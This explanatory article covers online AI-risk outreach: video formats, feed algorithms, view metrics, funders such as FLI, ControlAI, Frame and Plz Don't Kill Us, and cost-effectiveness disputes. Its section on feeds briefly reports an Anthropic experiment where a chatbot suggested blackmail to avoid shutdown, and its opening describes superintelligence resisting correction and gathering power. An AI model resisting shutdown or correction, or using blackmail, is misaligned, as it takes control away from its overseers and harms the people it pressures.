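# Viral media and short-form content about AI risk: reach, persuasion and oversimplification

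## What online AI risk content is and who makes it

Online AI risk content consists of videos, images and posts that warn the general public about dangers from artificial intelligence, especially existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Researchers and philosophers had argued about that risk for years in papers, books and long forum posts. In 2025 several groups began to pay and train creators, and to produce content themselves, to reach people on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram who would never read those texts.

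### The claim

AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system would pursue the goals its builders intended. With the wrong goals and far more ability than any human, it could resist correction, gather power and leave humanity dead or helpless. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, wanted its first long video on the subject to convey that superintelligence is plausible, might come soon, might settle much of how the coming decades go, and is not on track to go well. Accounts of expert opinion differ. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* page, top AI experts agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports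 that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. Both can be true, since a risk can deserve priority without being imminent.

### The formats

A meme is a captioned image or brief clip that people copy, alter and pass on. The X account @AISafetyMemes, for example, posts jokes, screenshots and clips of AI researchers and executives talking about extinction, most of them short enough to take in while scrolling.

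Short-form videos are vertical clips, usually under about three minutes, shown in feeds such as TikTok, Instagram Reels or YouTube Shorts. Michaël Trazzi, who also makes longer interviews, posts mostly podcast clips on his TikTok account. Marcus Abramovitch's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), which compares the cost-effectiveness of AI safety channels, puts Trazzi's output from June 2025 at about one clip a day and its cost at $2,000 a week.

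Explainers are longer, usually 5 to 45 minutes, and set out an argument or a story for non-specialists. The first long video on AI in Context, the YouTube channel of 80,000 Hours, retells *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that mixes forecasting with fiction and may end in human extinction. 80,000 Hours chose a story because it reasoned that people would watch a gripping one from a channel they had never heard of, but would watch a video on why AI might pose an existential risk only if they already trusted the presenter.

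Documentaries reach audiences through cinemas and streaming services, and their trailers and clips then circulate online. In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father for the first time, takes his worries about AI to experts. The film premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026 and opened in cinemas on 27 March. By mid-September it was on Netflix, according to Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). The center's three co-founders appear in the film, and its *The AI Doc* page offers viewers a discussion guide and a campaign to join. Roher's team also interviewed Emily M. Bender. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) call the film a vehicle for hype behind high production values and much prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, another film from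 the same festival.

The last format is the viral text thread, a series of linked posts that readers share as a unit. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team working to control superintelligent systems, explained his resignation in a thread on X. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

### How a feed picks a video

Most people who see a video about human extinction didn't search for it, but were shown it because a recommendation system predicted they would watch it. TikTok (2023) says its system starts with a large pool of videos that have passed moderation and estimates how likely each user is to finish, share, comment on or skip a given video. It combines these estimates into one score and fills the feed with the highest-scoring videos, replacing some that are too similar. Finishing a longer video counts heavily, while follower count is not a direct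 factor. An unknown account can therefore reach a very large audience with a single clip, and being established doesn't guarantee one.

Platforms have no data on how a new video will perform, so they first show it to a small audience. Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025) explains that a reel goes first to a small group of non-followers who seem likely to enjoy it. The best performers at each stage then go to a gradually wider group. The signals include watch time, retention, shares, likes and comments. Social Media Today reported that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, ranked watch time, likes and sends as the three most important. YouTube Shorts work in much the same way. Ritchie (2024), in *Rene's Top Five on YouTube*, likens a Short's first few hundred or thousand views to the first showings of a longer video's thumbnail, which YouTube uses to gauge how people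 respond. If the Short does worse than others in the feed, YouTube shows it to few more people, though it may become popular later.

This makes the opening especially important. Instagram tells creators to hook the viewer within three seconds. Even a good argument may never get past the first round if it needs forty seconds of setup.

On YouTube's home page, people decide whether to watch a longer video after seeing only its thumbnail and title. Each showing of a thumbnail is an impression, and the share of impressions that lead someone to watch is the click-through rate. Half of all channels and videos have a rate between 2% and 10%, according to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*. At those rates, the same video could get 2,000 views or 10,000 from 100,000 impressions. The gap then tends to widen, because the system offers the video to more or fewer people depending on how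 viewers behave.

Drew Spartz, who runs the AI risk channel Species, made a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. This is weaker evidence of the title's effect than it seems. YouTube warns creators against judging titles by switching them on a single video, since the people who see the second title are not the people who saw the first, though it accepts that a new title or thumbnail can be an effective way to get more views.

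The recommendation system discourages some exaggeration. When many people click on a video and leave because it doesn't live up to its title, its average viewing time falls and the system recommends it less. A video that is alarming throughout and holds its audience avoids this penalty, whether or not it is accurate.

### What the numbers count

YouTube's public view count measures how often a video starts playing, not how many people watch it. The company stopped requiring a minimum watch time for Shorts on 31 March 2025, so every start or replay now adds a view, and it extended the rule to all formats on 24 August 2026. Under the new definition, a view begins at the first frame, so hovering over a thumbnail until the video starts to play counts as a view (YouTube, 2026). The old measure, which requires a click or watching past the initial seconds, is now called an "engaged view" and appears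 only in creators' analytics. Search Engine Journal expects public counts to rise as a result (*YouTube Changes How It Counts Views On Long-Form & Live*), which makes comparisons between totals from before and after August 2026 unreliable. Paid showings can also add to the public total, according to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*, and one person can supply several views.

Watch time is the total number of minutes people spent watching a video. Accidental plays inflate it less than they inflate view counts, and YouTube uses it in recommendations. But a total of 60,000 minutes could mean that 1,000 people watched for an hour each or that 60,000 people gave up after a minute.

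Average percentage viewed is the share of a video's length that a typical playback covers. In an example from Google's technical documentation, a one-minute video gets 100 views, with half the viewers leaving after 15 seconds and half staying to the end. The average is 62.5%, though no viewer watched that share of the video. Percentages can also make short videos look more engaging than long ones that people watch for more minutes. Abramovitch assumed that people watch about a third of a typical video, and Trazzi replied that a good 12-minute video of his own holds viewers for around 40% of its length, while his most-viewed podcasts average 12%. At those rates, people would watch less than five minutes of the 12-minute video but more than fourteen minutes of a two-hour podcast.

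All three figures measure attention. They can be identical for a viewer who was convinced by the video, one who scorned it and one who had it on in the background.

### From Slaughterbots to a funded field

The first big hit was about weapons rather than extinction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had been campaigning against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, and felt that his message was not getting through. In an interview with Crowder (2017), Russell recalled a senior Defense Department official assuring him that such weapons posed no risk of taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell was actually worried that an attacker could launch as many of these weapons as it could buy, because nobody has to pilot them.

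*Slaughterbots*, a film lasting 7 minutes and 47 seconds, began as a one-page outline by Russell. A production company turned the outline into a script, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, paid for the filming. In the film, a chief executive goes on stage to show off a tiny drone that recognises faces and kills with an explosive charge. The drone is entirely computer-generated. Campaigners launched the film in November 2017 at a United Nations weapons meeting in Geneva, as Cussins (2017) reported in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, and it had hundreds of thousands of views within weeks. Some critics called the scenario unrealistic, and Jones (2021) mentioned this criticism in *Special Newsletter* when the institute released a sequel. Russell argued in 2017 that the weapon needed good engineering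 but no research breakthroughs, and that a wartime crash programme could produce it in under two years.

Robert Miles has spent about ten years making YouTube explainers on how AI systems could come to pursue the wrong goals. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, has paid for some of this work. His view counts are unremarkable, but when Abramovitch asked around fifty people to name AI safety creators, every one mentioned Miles first. Trazzi suspects this is mostly because Miles started earliest.

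In March 2023, during the boom in generative AI, the Center for Humane Technology released a recorded talk on the race between AI companies. Until then, the Center was best known for its criticism of social media. According to its *The AI Dilemma* page, the talk has 3.6 million views, though critics have alleged errors in it.

These were exceptions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and the people trained with that money went into AI companies, think tanks, universities and the federal government. Campaigners turned to mass audiences in 2025 and 2026 for several reasons. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade, decided that there was plenty of research on how AI might escape human control but too few people explaining it.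 Anger at AI companies was also growing on the left and the right, which made the public more willing to listen to campaigners.

The makers differ a good deal in size and method:

- 80,000 Hours runs AI in Context, with Instagram and TikTok accounts alongside the YouTube channel.
- Rational Animations makes animated explainers and told Abramovitch that its grants came to about $4.4 million, more than any other channel in the comparison had spent.
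- Species, Spartz's channel, had cost about $200,000 by September 2025, including a year of Spartz's own time, and had passed 300,000 subscribers by April 2026.
- ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays established YouTubers to cover the subject.
- The Frame Fellowship is an eight-week programme for experienced creators that ends with an event in Berkeley.
- Plz Don't Kill Us has its whole message in its name.

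The Future of Life Institute is mainly a funder. It launched its digital media accelerator in 2025, had backed 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. It looks for creators who already have a following and would work AI risk into their regular output, and it requires them to disclose the support. Its list of fundable ideas includes YouTube explainers, a daily news account on TikTok and a newsletter on safety research. As of September 2026, its three priorities are loss of control, the industry's race to replace people, and harms and incidents from advanced systems. So not everything it funds is about extinction, and one of its own examples is a short series on jobs.

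People who make, fund or criticise this content take four broad positions on it:

- Some want the largest possible audience, because they think most of the public has never heard the argument and will hear it only from creators it already watches.
- Others would rather have fewer people watch for longer, on the view that an hour of careful attention from someone able to act is worth more than a great many glances.
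- A third group would begin with harms that people already fear, such as lost jobs or damage to relationships, and bring in extinction later or leave it out.
- The last group distrusts emotional and sponsored campaigns altogether.

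## The case for reaching as many people as possible

Supporters of mass outreach believe that the public already agrees with them about AI but hasn't made it a priority. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast and want more careful development. But the issue lacks salience, the importance people give an issue compared with others. Wiblin thinks things would be much more likely to go well if AI risk became extremely important to these people and their governments knew it.

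The case for reaching a mass audience depends on how much a determined government could do, and Wiblin thinks it could do a great deal. He argues that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and that they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. The US government could therefore stop the race with little difficulty if this were its top priority. If China also came to see the race as unacceptably dangerous, a treaty would be far easier to reach. Wiblin accepts that the government would go this far only if AI risk were the country's first concern, or perhaps its second or third, and that it isn't yet.

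On this view, a video can help by reminding people of a concern they already have, even if it doesn't change their minds. A former communications director of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes this case on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, in a proposal for a year's salary to make political news videos about AI. He or she describes the main work as explaining the extinction threat, which often "simply means reminding people what they already think", and making them come across it more times a day. Short clips suit that purpose because a feed can show someone the same warning several times a week.

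### From views to policy

The full argument has several steps, each leading to the next. People see the content, more of them become aware of the risk, the issue becomes more salient, politicians start to fear blame for ignoring it, and policy changes. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

People certainly see the content, but what they take away from it is mostly assumed, because nearly all the results its makers cite are measures of attention, such as views and followers.

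The claim that majorities already want caution has good support, at least in the United States. Wiblin links to a news story about a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly.

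"Too quickly" is milder than "dangerously fast", though, and people can think AI is developing too quickly without fearing extinction. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers. One of their interviewees, a truck driver from Minnesota, said he worried most about job losses.

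Wiblin also says that people want more care even if it shrinks America's lead over China. AP-NORC asked respondents how important each goal was, without making them choose between the two. In a Fox News poll that did require a choice, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025).

Polling supports Wiblin's claim that AI isn't yet a top priority. A week before the November 2026 midterm elections, Gallup reported that voters' top concerns were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). AI was not in the top three despite heavy news coverage. Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found that AI featured in about 10% of stories across more than 1,600 English-language news outlets between January 2025 and June 2026, against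 roughly 2% for climate change. Much of that coverage presumably had nothing to do with losing control of AI, so content focused on that risk might still do better. But neither Wiblin nor the PauseAI proposal offers direct evidence that online video makes AI a higher priority for the public. Wiblin says that opinion on AI is flexible and already shifting, and expects future incidents to cause sudden jumps in concern. If incidents cause most of the increase, the videos may be most useful for preparing people to understand those incidents.

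Climate change gives some idea of what happens when most people worry about an issue but few put it first. In *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one* (2026), Danielle Deiseroth of the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, argues that climate messages always poll well but bring politicians little benefit, because the issue isn't salient. Searchlight has a side in this dispute, having urged Democrats to stop mentioning climate change, and researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, have concluded that emphasising it helps politicians modestly. Still, Democrats have behaved much as Deiseroth's argument would predict. They talked about climate constantly during the 2020 primaries and have since moved on to affordability, Israel and confronting Trump, according to *The Earth is sizzling, but climate isn't a hot topic for Democrats* (Riccardi, McDermott and Willingham,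 2026).

The same history shows that public attention can fade. Akehurst (2026), in *Did the 2026 heatwaves move public opinion?*, applies Anthony Downs's 1972 idea of the issue-attention cycle. At first an issue worries only experts and activists, then it suddenly gains public attention and prompts mass demands for action. Later people get bored, the costs of acting become clearer and attention moves elsewhere, but the laws and institutions that governments set up at the peak continue. Akehurst thinks this describes climate policy in Britain and Europe from 2018 to 2026 quite well. This suggests that a short peak in attention might be enough for AI campaigners if they have workable policies ready when it comes.

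The last steps are the most speculative. Wiblin writes, plausibly but without examples, that politicians are particularly scared of being blamed for a disaster if they were warned and had an obvious chance to act. In the PauseAI proposal, public understanding instead makes politicians comfortable discussing extinction. The proposal cites the more than 100 UK lawmakers who have joined a ControlAI campaign as evidence that politicians are easier to win over than many people assume. Joining a campaign falls short of passing a law, though, and the proposal doesn't trace any of those lawmakers' support to a video.

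Posts about AI could also affect policy without persuading other members of the public, by correcting what officials believe voters think. Wiblin says that someone is funding bot farms on X to create the impression that most people want to speed up AI and oppose regulation, and suspects that this works because journalists and officials spend so much time there. Wiblin therefore asks ordinary people to post their real opinions repeatedly, on every platform. These posts would be informative only if they were sincere.

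### Trazzi's case for TikTok

In August 2025 Michaël Trazzi asked donors on Manifund for $40,000 to post AI clips every day for 20 weeks. Trazzi argued that most outreach was aimed at people who watch long YouTube videos and missed younger people who get their information from TikTok, which has 150 million active users in Britain and the United States. Trazzi said the clips had reached over a million people in two weeks, but the figure in the proposal is the number of views on TikTok and YouTube combined.

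The evidence on age fit this argument poorly. Trazzi's own data showed that the viewers were mainly over 24, and even over 34, and lived in high-income countries. The proposal's example of young talent worth reaching was Alice Blair, who had dropped out of MIT to work as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, but Blair had never used TikTok. Trazzi replied that short clips were still neglected, and that most other outreach also misses people who avoid social media altogether.

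The price was the stronger part of the case. For $2,000 a week, Trazzi hoped to deliver 500,000 views, or $4 per thousand, against $5 to $15 for TikTok advertisements. At the proposal's more cautious forecast of 325,000 views, the cost would be just over $6 per thousand, no better than the cheapest advertisements. Trazzi later reported 2.4 million views for the two weeks from 24 August to 7 September, or about $1.70 per thousand. He and Marcus Abramovitch disagree about how much such views are worth.

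Many of these views were of clips about topics other than catastrophe. The most popular examples in Trazzi's early updates were clips of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that a court case could expose people's ChatGPT logs (600,000 views) and talking about chatbots that flatter their users (400,000). A clip of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, describing how AI progress might suddenly accelerate got 55,000. A later clip of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), saying that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence got 68,000. There were exceptions, such as a clip of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that touched on AI systems improving themselves and reached 1.2 million.

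Trazzi chose this mixture deliberately. General clips establish that AI matters and make viewers more receptive to later warnings. The feed then shows more of the same to anyone who responds. Trazzi calls this "progressive exposure" and says most people who ended up working on AI safety had to encounter the subject several times before they acted. About 3% to 4% of viewers liked, shared, commented or followed, and around 0.5% clicked through to the profile.

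The clips did not ask viewers to do anything. Trazzi said that ending with a call to action makes people leave instead of watching again, so TikTok shows the video to fewer people. Omitting it makes sense for maximising reach, but also removes the most obvious way to turn attention into political pressure. One supporter, Nathan Metzger, raised this problem and pointed out that some of the most-watched clips barely touched on AI safety. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, was not confident that the project was a good idea but paid for another month because it seemed worth finding out.

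### Borrowing an established audience

ControlAI's view counts show why it pays established YouTubers. All the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had a total of just over 8,000 views by April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million views and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million, which together is more than 400 times the total for its own videos.

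Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, told the newspaper that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that creators are a major source of information for most people, including him. The partnerships solve the problem of distribution, because a channel with millions of subscribers already has an audience for each upload. They may also help with trust, since viewers who would ignore a campaign group might listen to a presenter they have watched for years.

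The numbers are much stronger evidence of distribution than of trust. SciShow's viewers came for the channel and would probably have watched an episode on another subject in similar numbers. A well-liked presenter also may not endorse the message. Hank Green, who made the SciShow deal with ControlAI, said he wanted to give viewers a variety of views on AI, and that he personally leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers who trust Green might become more interested in AI risk without becoming more worried about it. Someone who cares mainly about salience could still count that as a success, but a much smaller one than 1.8 million views suggests.

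### The Frame Fellowship

Sponsoring famous creators gets expensive if every new video needs another payment. The alternative is to find people who will keep making videos about AI after the money stops. This is hard to do by careful selection alone, because a few videos get most of the views. Drew Spartz of the YouTube channel Species has argued that a video 10% better than its competitors may get ten times as many views instead of 10% more. So it makes sense to back many people and have them try many things.

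The first Frame Fellowship ran for eight weeks in San Francisco between January and March 2026. It was the project of Austin Chen and a recent UCLA graduate who had turned down a consulting job after reading *AI 2027*. One of its organisers, Mox, had earlier advertised a longer programme for twenty creators as "attention arbitrage", based on an estimate that a dollar spent on AI safety video bought about two hours of viewing time. According to *The Frame Fellowship*, Frame paid for fellows' flights, housing and meals and gave them a stipend. In return, 60% of what they made during the programme had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe.

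One fellow, Janet Oganah, shows what the organisers hoped to gain. Oganah was born in Kenya, has lived most of her adult life in London and posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mainly about AI and work. About 70% of her audience are women, and many belong to the African diaspora. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". A researcher from Berkeley would struggle to reach the same people and would probably be less convincing to those who did watch.

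In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026), Frame's co-founder calls the first round a success. The 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, produced over 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million or more views, or about 27,000 per piece. ControlAI's two sponsored videos got nearly half as many views as all 11 fellows combined, so Frame isn't obviously a better way to buy attention in the short run.

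The better argument for the fellowship is that its creators continue afterwards. Many fellows' audiences grew two- to twelvefold, and 60% of fellows went on to receive funding, contracts or partnerships. But the organisations behind these deals included the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, so this mostly shows that groups already in the field liked the fellows' work, not yet that fellows can earn a living from an audience. The co-founder's first lesson was to optimise for inputs, such as more videos and faster feedback, on the theory that outcomes follow. That's reasonable advice for a creator, but funders would still need to measure outcomes to know whether the theory is true.

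A second cohort of 14 ran from 7 September to 15 November 2026. *Meet the fellows* (2026) describes a group that leaned towards experienced professionals, including a former CNBC correspondent, an investigative journalist with decades of experience and the founder of an interview channel with more than a million subscribers. Several were to work with AI safety organisations and publicise their research. Frame does not appear to have published results for this group yet.

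### Plz Don't Kill Us

Plz Don't Kill Us took the idea of making many attempts much further. Nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, lived rent-free for July 2026 at Lighthaven, a converted hotel and clubhouse in Berkeley for people worried about AI. They had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the 11:59 pm deadline had to leave. MIRI, one of the oldest organisations working on existential risk from AI, partly funded the project. Its founders were Aella, a writer, amateur data scientist and sex worker with a large online following, and Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven.

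The fellows didn't have to mention AI, and the organisers tried very hard to convince them of this, according to *Plz Don't Kill Us*, an account of the programme in Transformer, a publication that covers AI. The organisers banned only videos that were needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed". They reasoned that audiences can tell when someone has taken up a cause because an organisation wanted them to, and that a creator who builds a following around fashion or jokes and later becomes worried about AI would be more believable. Avalon Warren, who had 1.3 million followers on Instagram and TikTok and posted mostly about hair, makeup and fashion, came close to the organisers' idea of success that July with a video about a security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

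The organisers also wanted to get to know famous people. A creator they had helped early on might answer the phone in an emergency years later, and might attract other celebrities in the meantime. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," said keltan, an organiser who works for MIRI. This makes the project hard to judge by its first month. It's also hard to disprove the value of these contacts, because it's difficult to tell whether they would help until someone asks them.

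By the measures available so far, the results were mixed. Most fellows did not go viral. The most-viewed video on the programme's feed was a sketch about a woman who runs to hug her best friend, then confesses to texting an ex-boyfriend. Another of the most popular showed a fellow trying to make salt from tears. The main success on an AI topic, with more than 6 million views, was a clip about data centres' water use, not extinction. Keltan had hoped the programme would get more views per dollar than advertising. Afterwards, keltan said its main contribution had been finding overlooked, valuable people and getting them to work on the most important problem.

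The freedom to disagree had less effect than the organisers intended. Fernandez said he would encourage a fellow who wanted to argue against taking existential risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that made that argument. This may be because people who share the founders' views were more likely to apply, or because a month in the same house brought everyone closer together. Either explanation weakens the idea that these are independent voices, and critics have gone further, accusing the organisers of manufacturing a grassroots movement. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the fellows, suspected that the programme could only reach people who already agreed with its founders unless it had a moral argument that appeals to the left or the right.

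### Fernandez's doubts

Fernandez nearly pulled out before the programme began. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk* (2026), he says that people who raise public alarm about AI, himself included, are promoting "a kind of mass moral panic". He uses the term whether or not the alarm is justified, because the people behind the 1980s panic over Dungeons & Dragons were also sure they were right. He writes that such movements have a bad record and sometimes backfire, as when climate activists campaigned to close nuclear power stations. He concludes that people warning about AI have a special duty to be reasonable.

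A programme designed to produce viral videos is hard to reconcile with that duty. Fernandez expected its output to be less careful, on average, than that of established AI safety groups. Content spreads when it makes people feel something, especially anger or moral outrage, so choosing creators for their viral potential favours those who are good at provoking such feelings. In April 2026, a few days before applications were due to open, someone attacked Sam Altman's home. The suspect appeared to share at least some of the ideas that Fernandez wanted to promote, and Fernandez took eight hours to decide whether to go ahead with the programme.

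Fernandez was persuaded by a simple argument that private companies are gambling with everyone's lives and that, other things being equal, it is better for more people to know this. One objection is that sceptics tend to judge a cause by the average quality of the arguments they have heard for it, so many weak videos could make good arguments less persuasive. Fernandez agreed that this made sense, but thought it too clever to outweigh the simple case for telling people. His rule is that elaborate arguments against a simple, good idea have to be unusually strong. But moral panics usually have a simple argument behind them too, as when parents who believed that a game was harming children thought that more people should know.

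Fernandez's other argument is stronger. He describes a trade-off between how many people a video reaches and how well they think after watching it, and says the best choice is unlikely to lie at either extreme. He thinks Robert Miles and AI in Context do well on both, but they mostly reach the same young, technically minded men as the rest of the field. People can reasonably disagree about how much rigour to give up for a broader audience, but they need to argue for a particular balance rather than just say that more rigour is always better.

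He also sets limits. He accepts using charm or good looks to get people to watch an argument, but not to make the argument seem stronger. He would correct creators who misled people through carelessness and eventually disown those who kept doing it, and he does not tolerate incitement to violence. He worries most about creators who somehow make their audiences think less clearly without saying anything he can prove false.

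Fernandez agreed to run the programme once as a trial, and said it might not be worth repeating. When Transformer published its article, the programme's website already had an "apply for next time" button, although the organisers had not yet carried out a full review. They do not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

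## The case for depth over views, and how a view is valued

A hundred viewers who go on to work on AI risk may do more good than a million who watch a clip and scroll on. People who take this view judge a video by what its viewers do afterwards. They don't object to large audiences, but they expect most viewers to do very little until they understand the argument well. According to *Co-found Lens Academy with me*, a recruitment post for a small online school, far too few people understand the danger from superintelligence deeply enough to act on it.

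The school's founder, Luc Brinkman, visited the Plz Don't Kill Us fellows in 2026 and urged them to stop chasing views. He argues that creators reduce existential risk only by getting viewers to do things they would not otherwise have done, such as changing careers, donating, voting differently or talking to friends. Making a viewer terrified of extinction doesn't reduce the risk if the viewer then changes nothing.

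Brinkman most wants viewers to study. A video only has to interest someone enough to click a link to a school such as Lens Academy or BlueDot Impact, which can then teach them in depth, ideally through about 25 hours of coursework. Brinkman expects people to sign letters and donate more reliably after that much study than after a clip, and so recommends linking to a course even when a creator's main aim is signatures or donations. Brinkman also wants creators to count the people who click through each month. By that measure, a video with 50,000 views that sends 200 people to a course beats one with a million views that sends 100. Michaël Trazzi left calls to action out of his TikTok clips because they reduce views, whereas Brinkman would accept fewer views in at least some videos.

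Clicks are closer than views to what campaigners want, but they don't show how many people finish a course or what they do next. Brinkman gives no figures on either, and has an interest in sending people to courses. There is also little track record yet, since Lens Academy's first trial group had 20 students and ran for seven weeks, according to *Superintelligence risk education that scales*.

### The people who credit Robert Miles

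The best evidence for depth comes from Robert Miles, whose explainers have never had enormous audiences. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) grant report, which announced another $60,000 for Miles, reported about 20,000 views for a typical video on his own channel and often more than 100,000 when he appeared on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. A single good TikTok clip can get more views than that in a day.

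Yet three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. A survey that the organisation AI Safety Support sent out in early 2021 to anyone interested in the field also hints at the videos' influence. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the survey's organiser estimated that half of the respondents came from Miles's audience, judging by when their answers arrived.

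Neither piece of evidence is strong. The survey suggests that Miles's viewers are interested enough in AI safety to fill in a form about it, but that interest may be why they started watching. Of the fifty or so people Abramovitch asked about AI safety creators, about 46 were at Mox or at a social event called Taco Tuesday, and he accepts that this tilted the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety. People there are the most likely to have been influenced by the videos. Nobody has counted the viewers who watched for years and did nothing, or the researchers who would have found the field anyway.

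Still, if even a few dozen people owe their careers to Miles's videos, the videos were cheap compared with most ways of recruiting researchers. Miles hadn't kept close track of his funding, but he used an AI research tool to estimate the total at about $300,000. A donor choosing between channels today, however, can't wait ten years to see who changes jobs.

### A formula for attention

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, who distributes money to projects through Manifund, and Austin Chen, who works there, tried to give donors something they could use sooner. They took as their model GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its cost-effectiveness calculations for anyone to check. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, score channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVMs) per dollar:

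QAVMs per dollar = (views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

The first three terms give plain viewer-minutes. The other three are quality weights:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person chosen at random from the whole world counts as 1, and someone with more influence, money or talent counts for more. Abramovitch expects values between 0.1 and 100, mostly between 1 and 10, but suggests that an audience consisting only of the US president might deserve a billion.
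- Qf is the fidelity of the message, which covers both how important the message is and how well the video gets it across. The average Robert Miles video counts as 1. If a donor would give up four minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, that video gets a quarter. Normal values run from 0.01 to 10.
- Qm is the alignment of the message with the donor's own values, from 1 for the message the donor most wants people to hear to −1 for its exact opposite. If a donor most wants viewers to change careers, and thinks a call to pause AI is half as good, a video calling for a pause gets 0.5.

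Suppose 100,000 people watch 40% of a ten-minute video, which makes 400,000 viewer-minutes. An audience weight of 4, a fidelity of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.75 multiply to 1.5, so the video is worth 600,000 QAVMs. If it cost $5,000 to make, that is 120 QAVMs per dollar.

Cost includes a fair wage for anyone who worked unpaid, because otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves. Abramovitch subtracts advertising and sponsorship income from this cost. For creators who didn't share their data, he assumed that people watch a third of each video.

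Good channels came out at 150 to 300 QAVMs per dollar, or two and a half to five hours of adjusted attention. Abramovitch estimated that paying to promote an existing YouTube video buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement also buys about 8, or 24 after tripling the audience weight because most viewers are American. Paying people the global average wage to watch would buy 10. The figures for these alternatives are far lower than those for good channels, even though they leave out the cost of making anything to show.

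The top scores went to well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes and to two creators who earn money from their work, Drew Spartz's Species and the interview podcast Cognitive Revolution. Short clips and long podcasts generally did badly. Cognitive Revolution is also a podcast, but subtracting its revenue from its costs tripled its score. Abramovitch put those costs at $750,000 over two years and the revenue at $500,000. When a commenter objected that the metric almost guaranteed a poor result for short clips, Abramovitch said the claim about video length was very weak because the sample was so small.

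Some of the inputs were also badly wrong. Abramovitch had estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for Miles's channel and $1 million in costs over ten years. Miles replied that YouTube's records showed 46.4 million minutes, and that his Computerphile appearances added an estimated 97 million more. Using those minutes and the $300,000 in grants, he calculated that the comparison had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Chen answered that the $1 million was supposed to include Miles's unpaid time. Adding the Computerphile minutes is also questionable, because somebody else presumably paid to film and edit those videos. A more cautious correction, changing only the minutes for Miles's own channel, would raise his score by about half. Leaving quality aside, the score of the best-known creator in the field could therefore be too low by a factor of anywhere from 1.5 to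 15.

Chen was more confident in the ranking than in what one QAVM is worth, and said it's good to have some made-up numbers. He and Abramovitch invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own weights, and their work prompted some debate. Chen wasn't a disinterested evaluator, since his introduction to the results also mentioned that Manifund might run a creator fellowship at Mox. Mox soon advertised one, with an estimate of two hours of viewing per dollar that wasn't adjusted for quality.

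### Trazzi's clips: 18 or 389?

The fiercest dispute was over Trazzi's TikTok clips. Trazzi complained in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* that the comparison scored them at 18 per dollar when the correct figure was 389. That would move them from near the bottom of the table to above the range for good channels.

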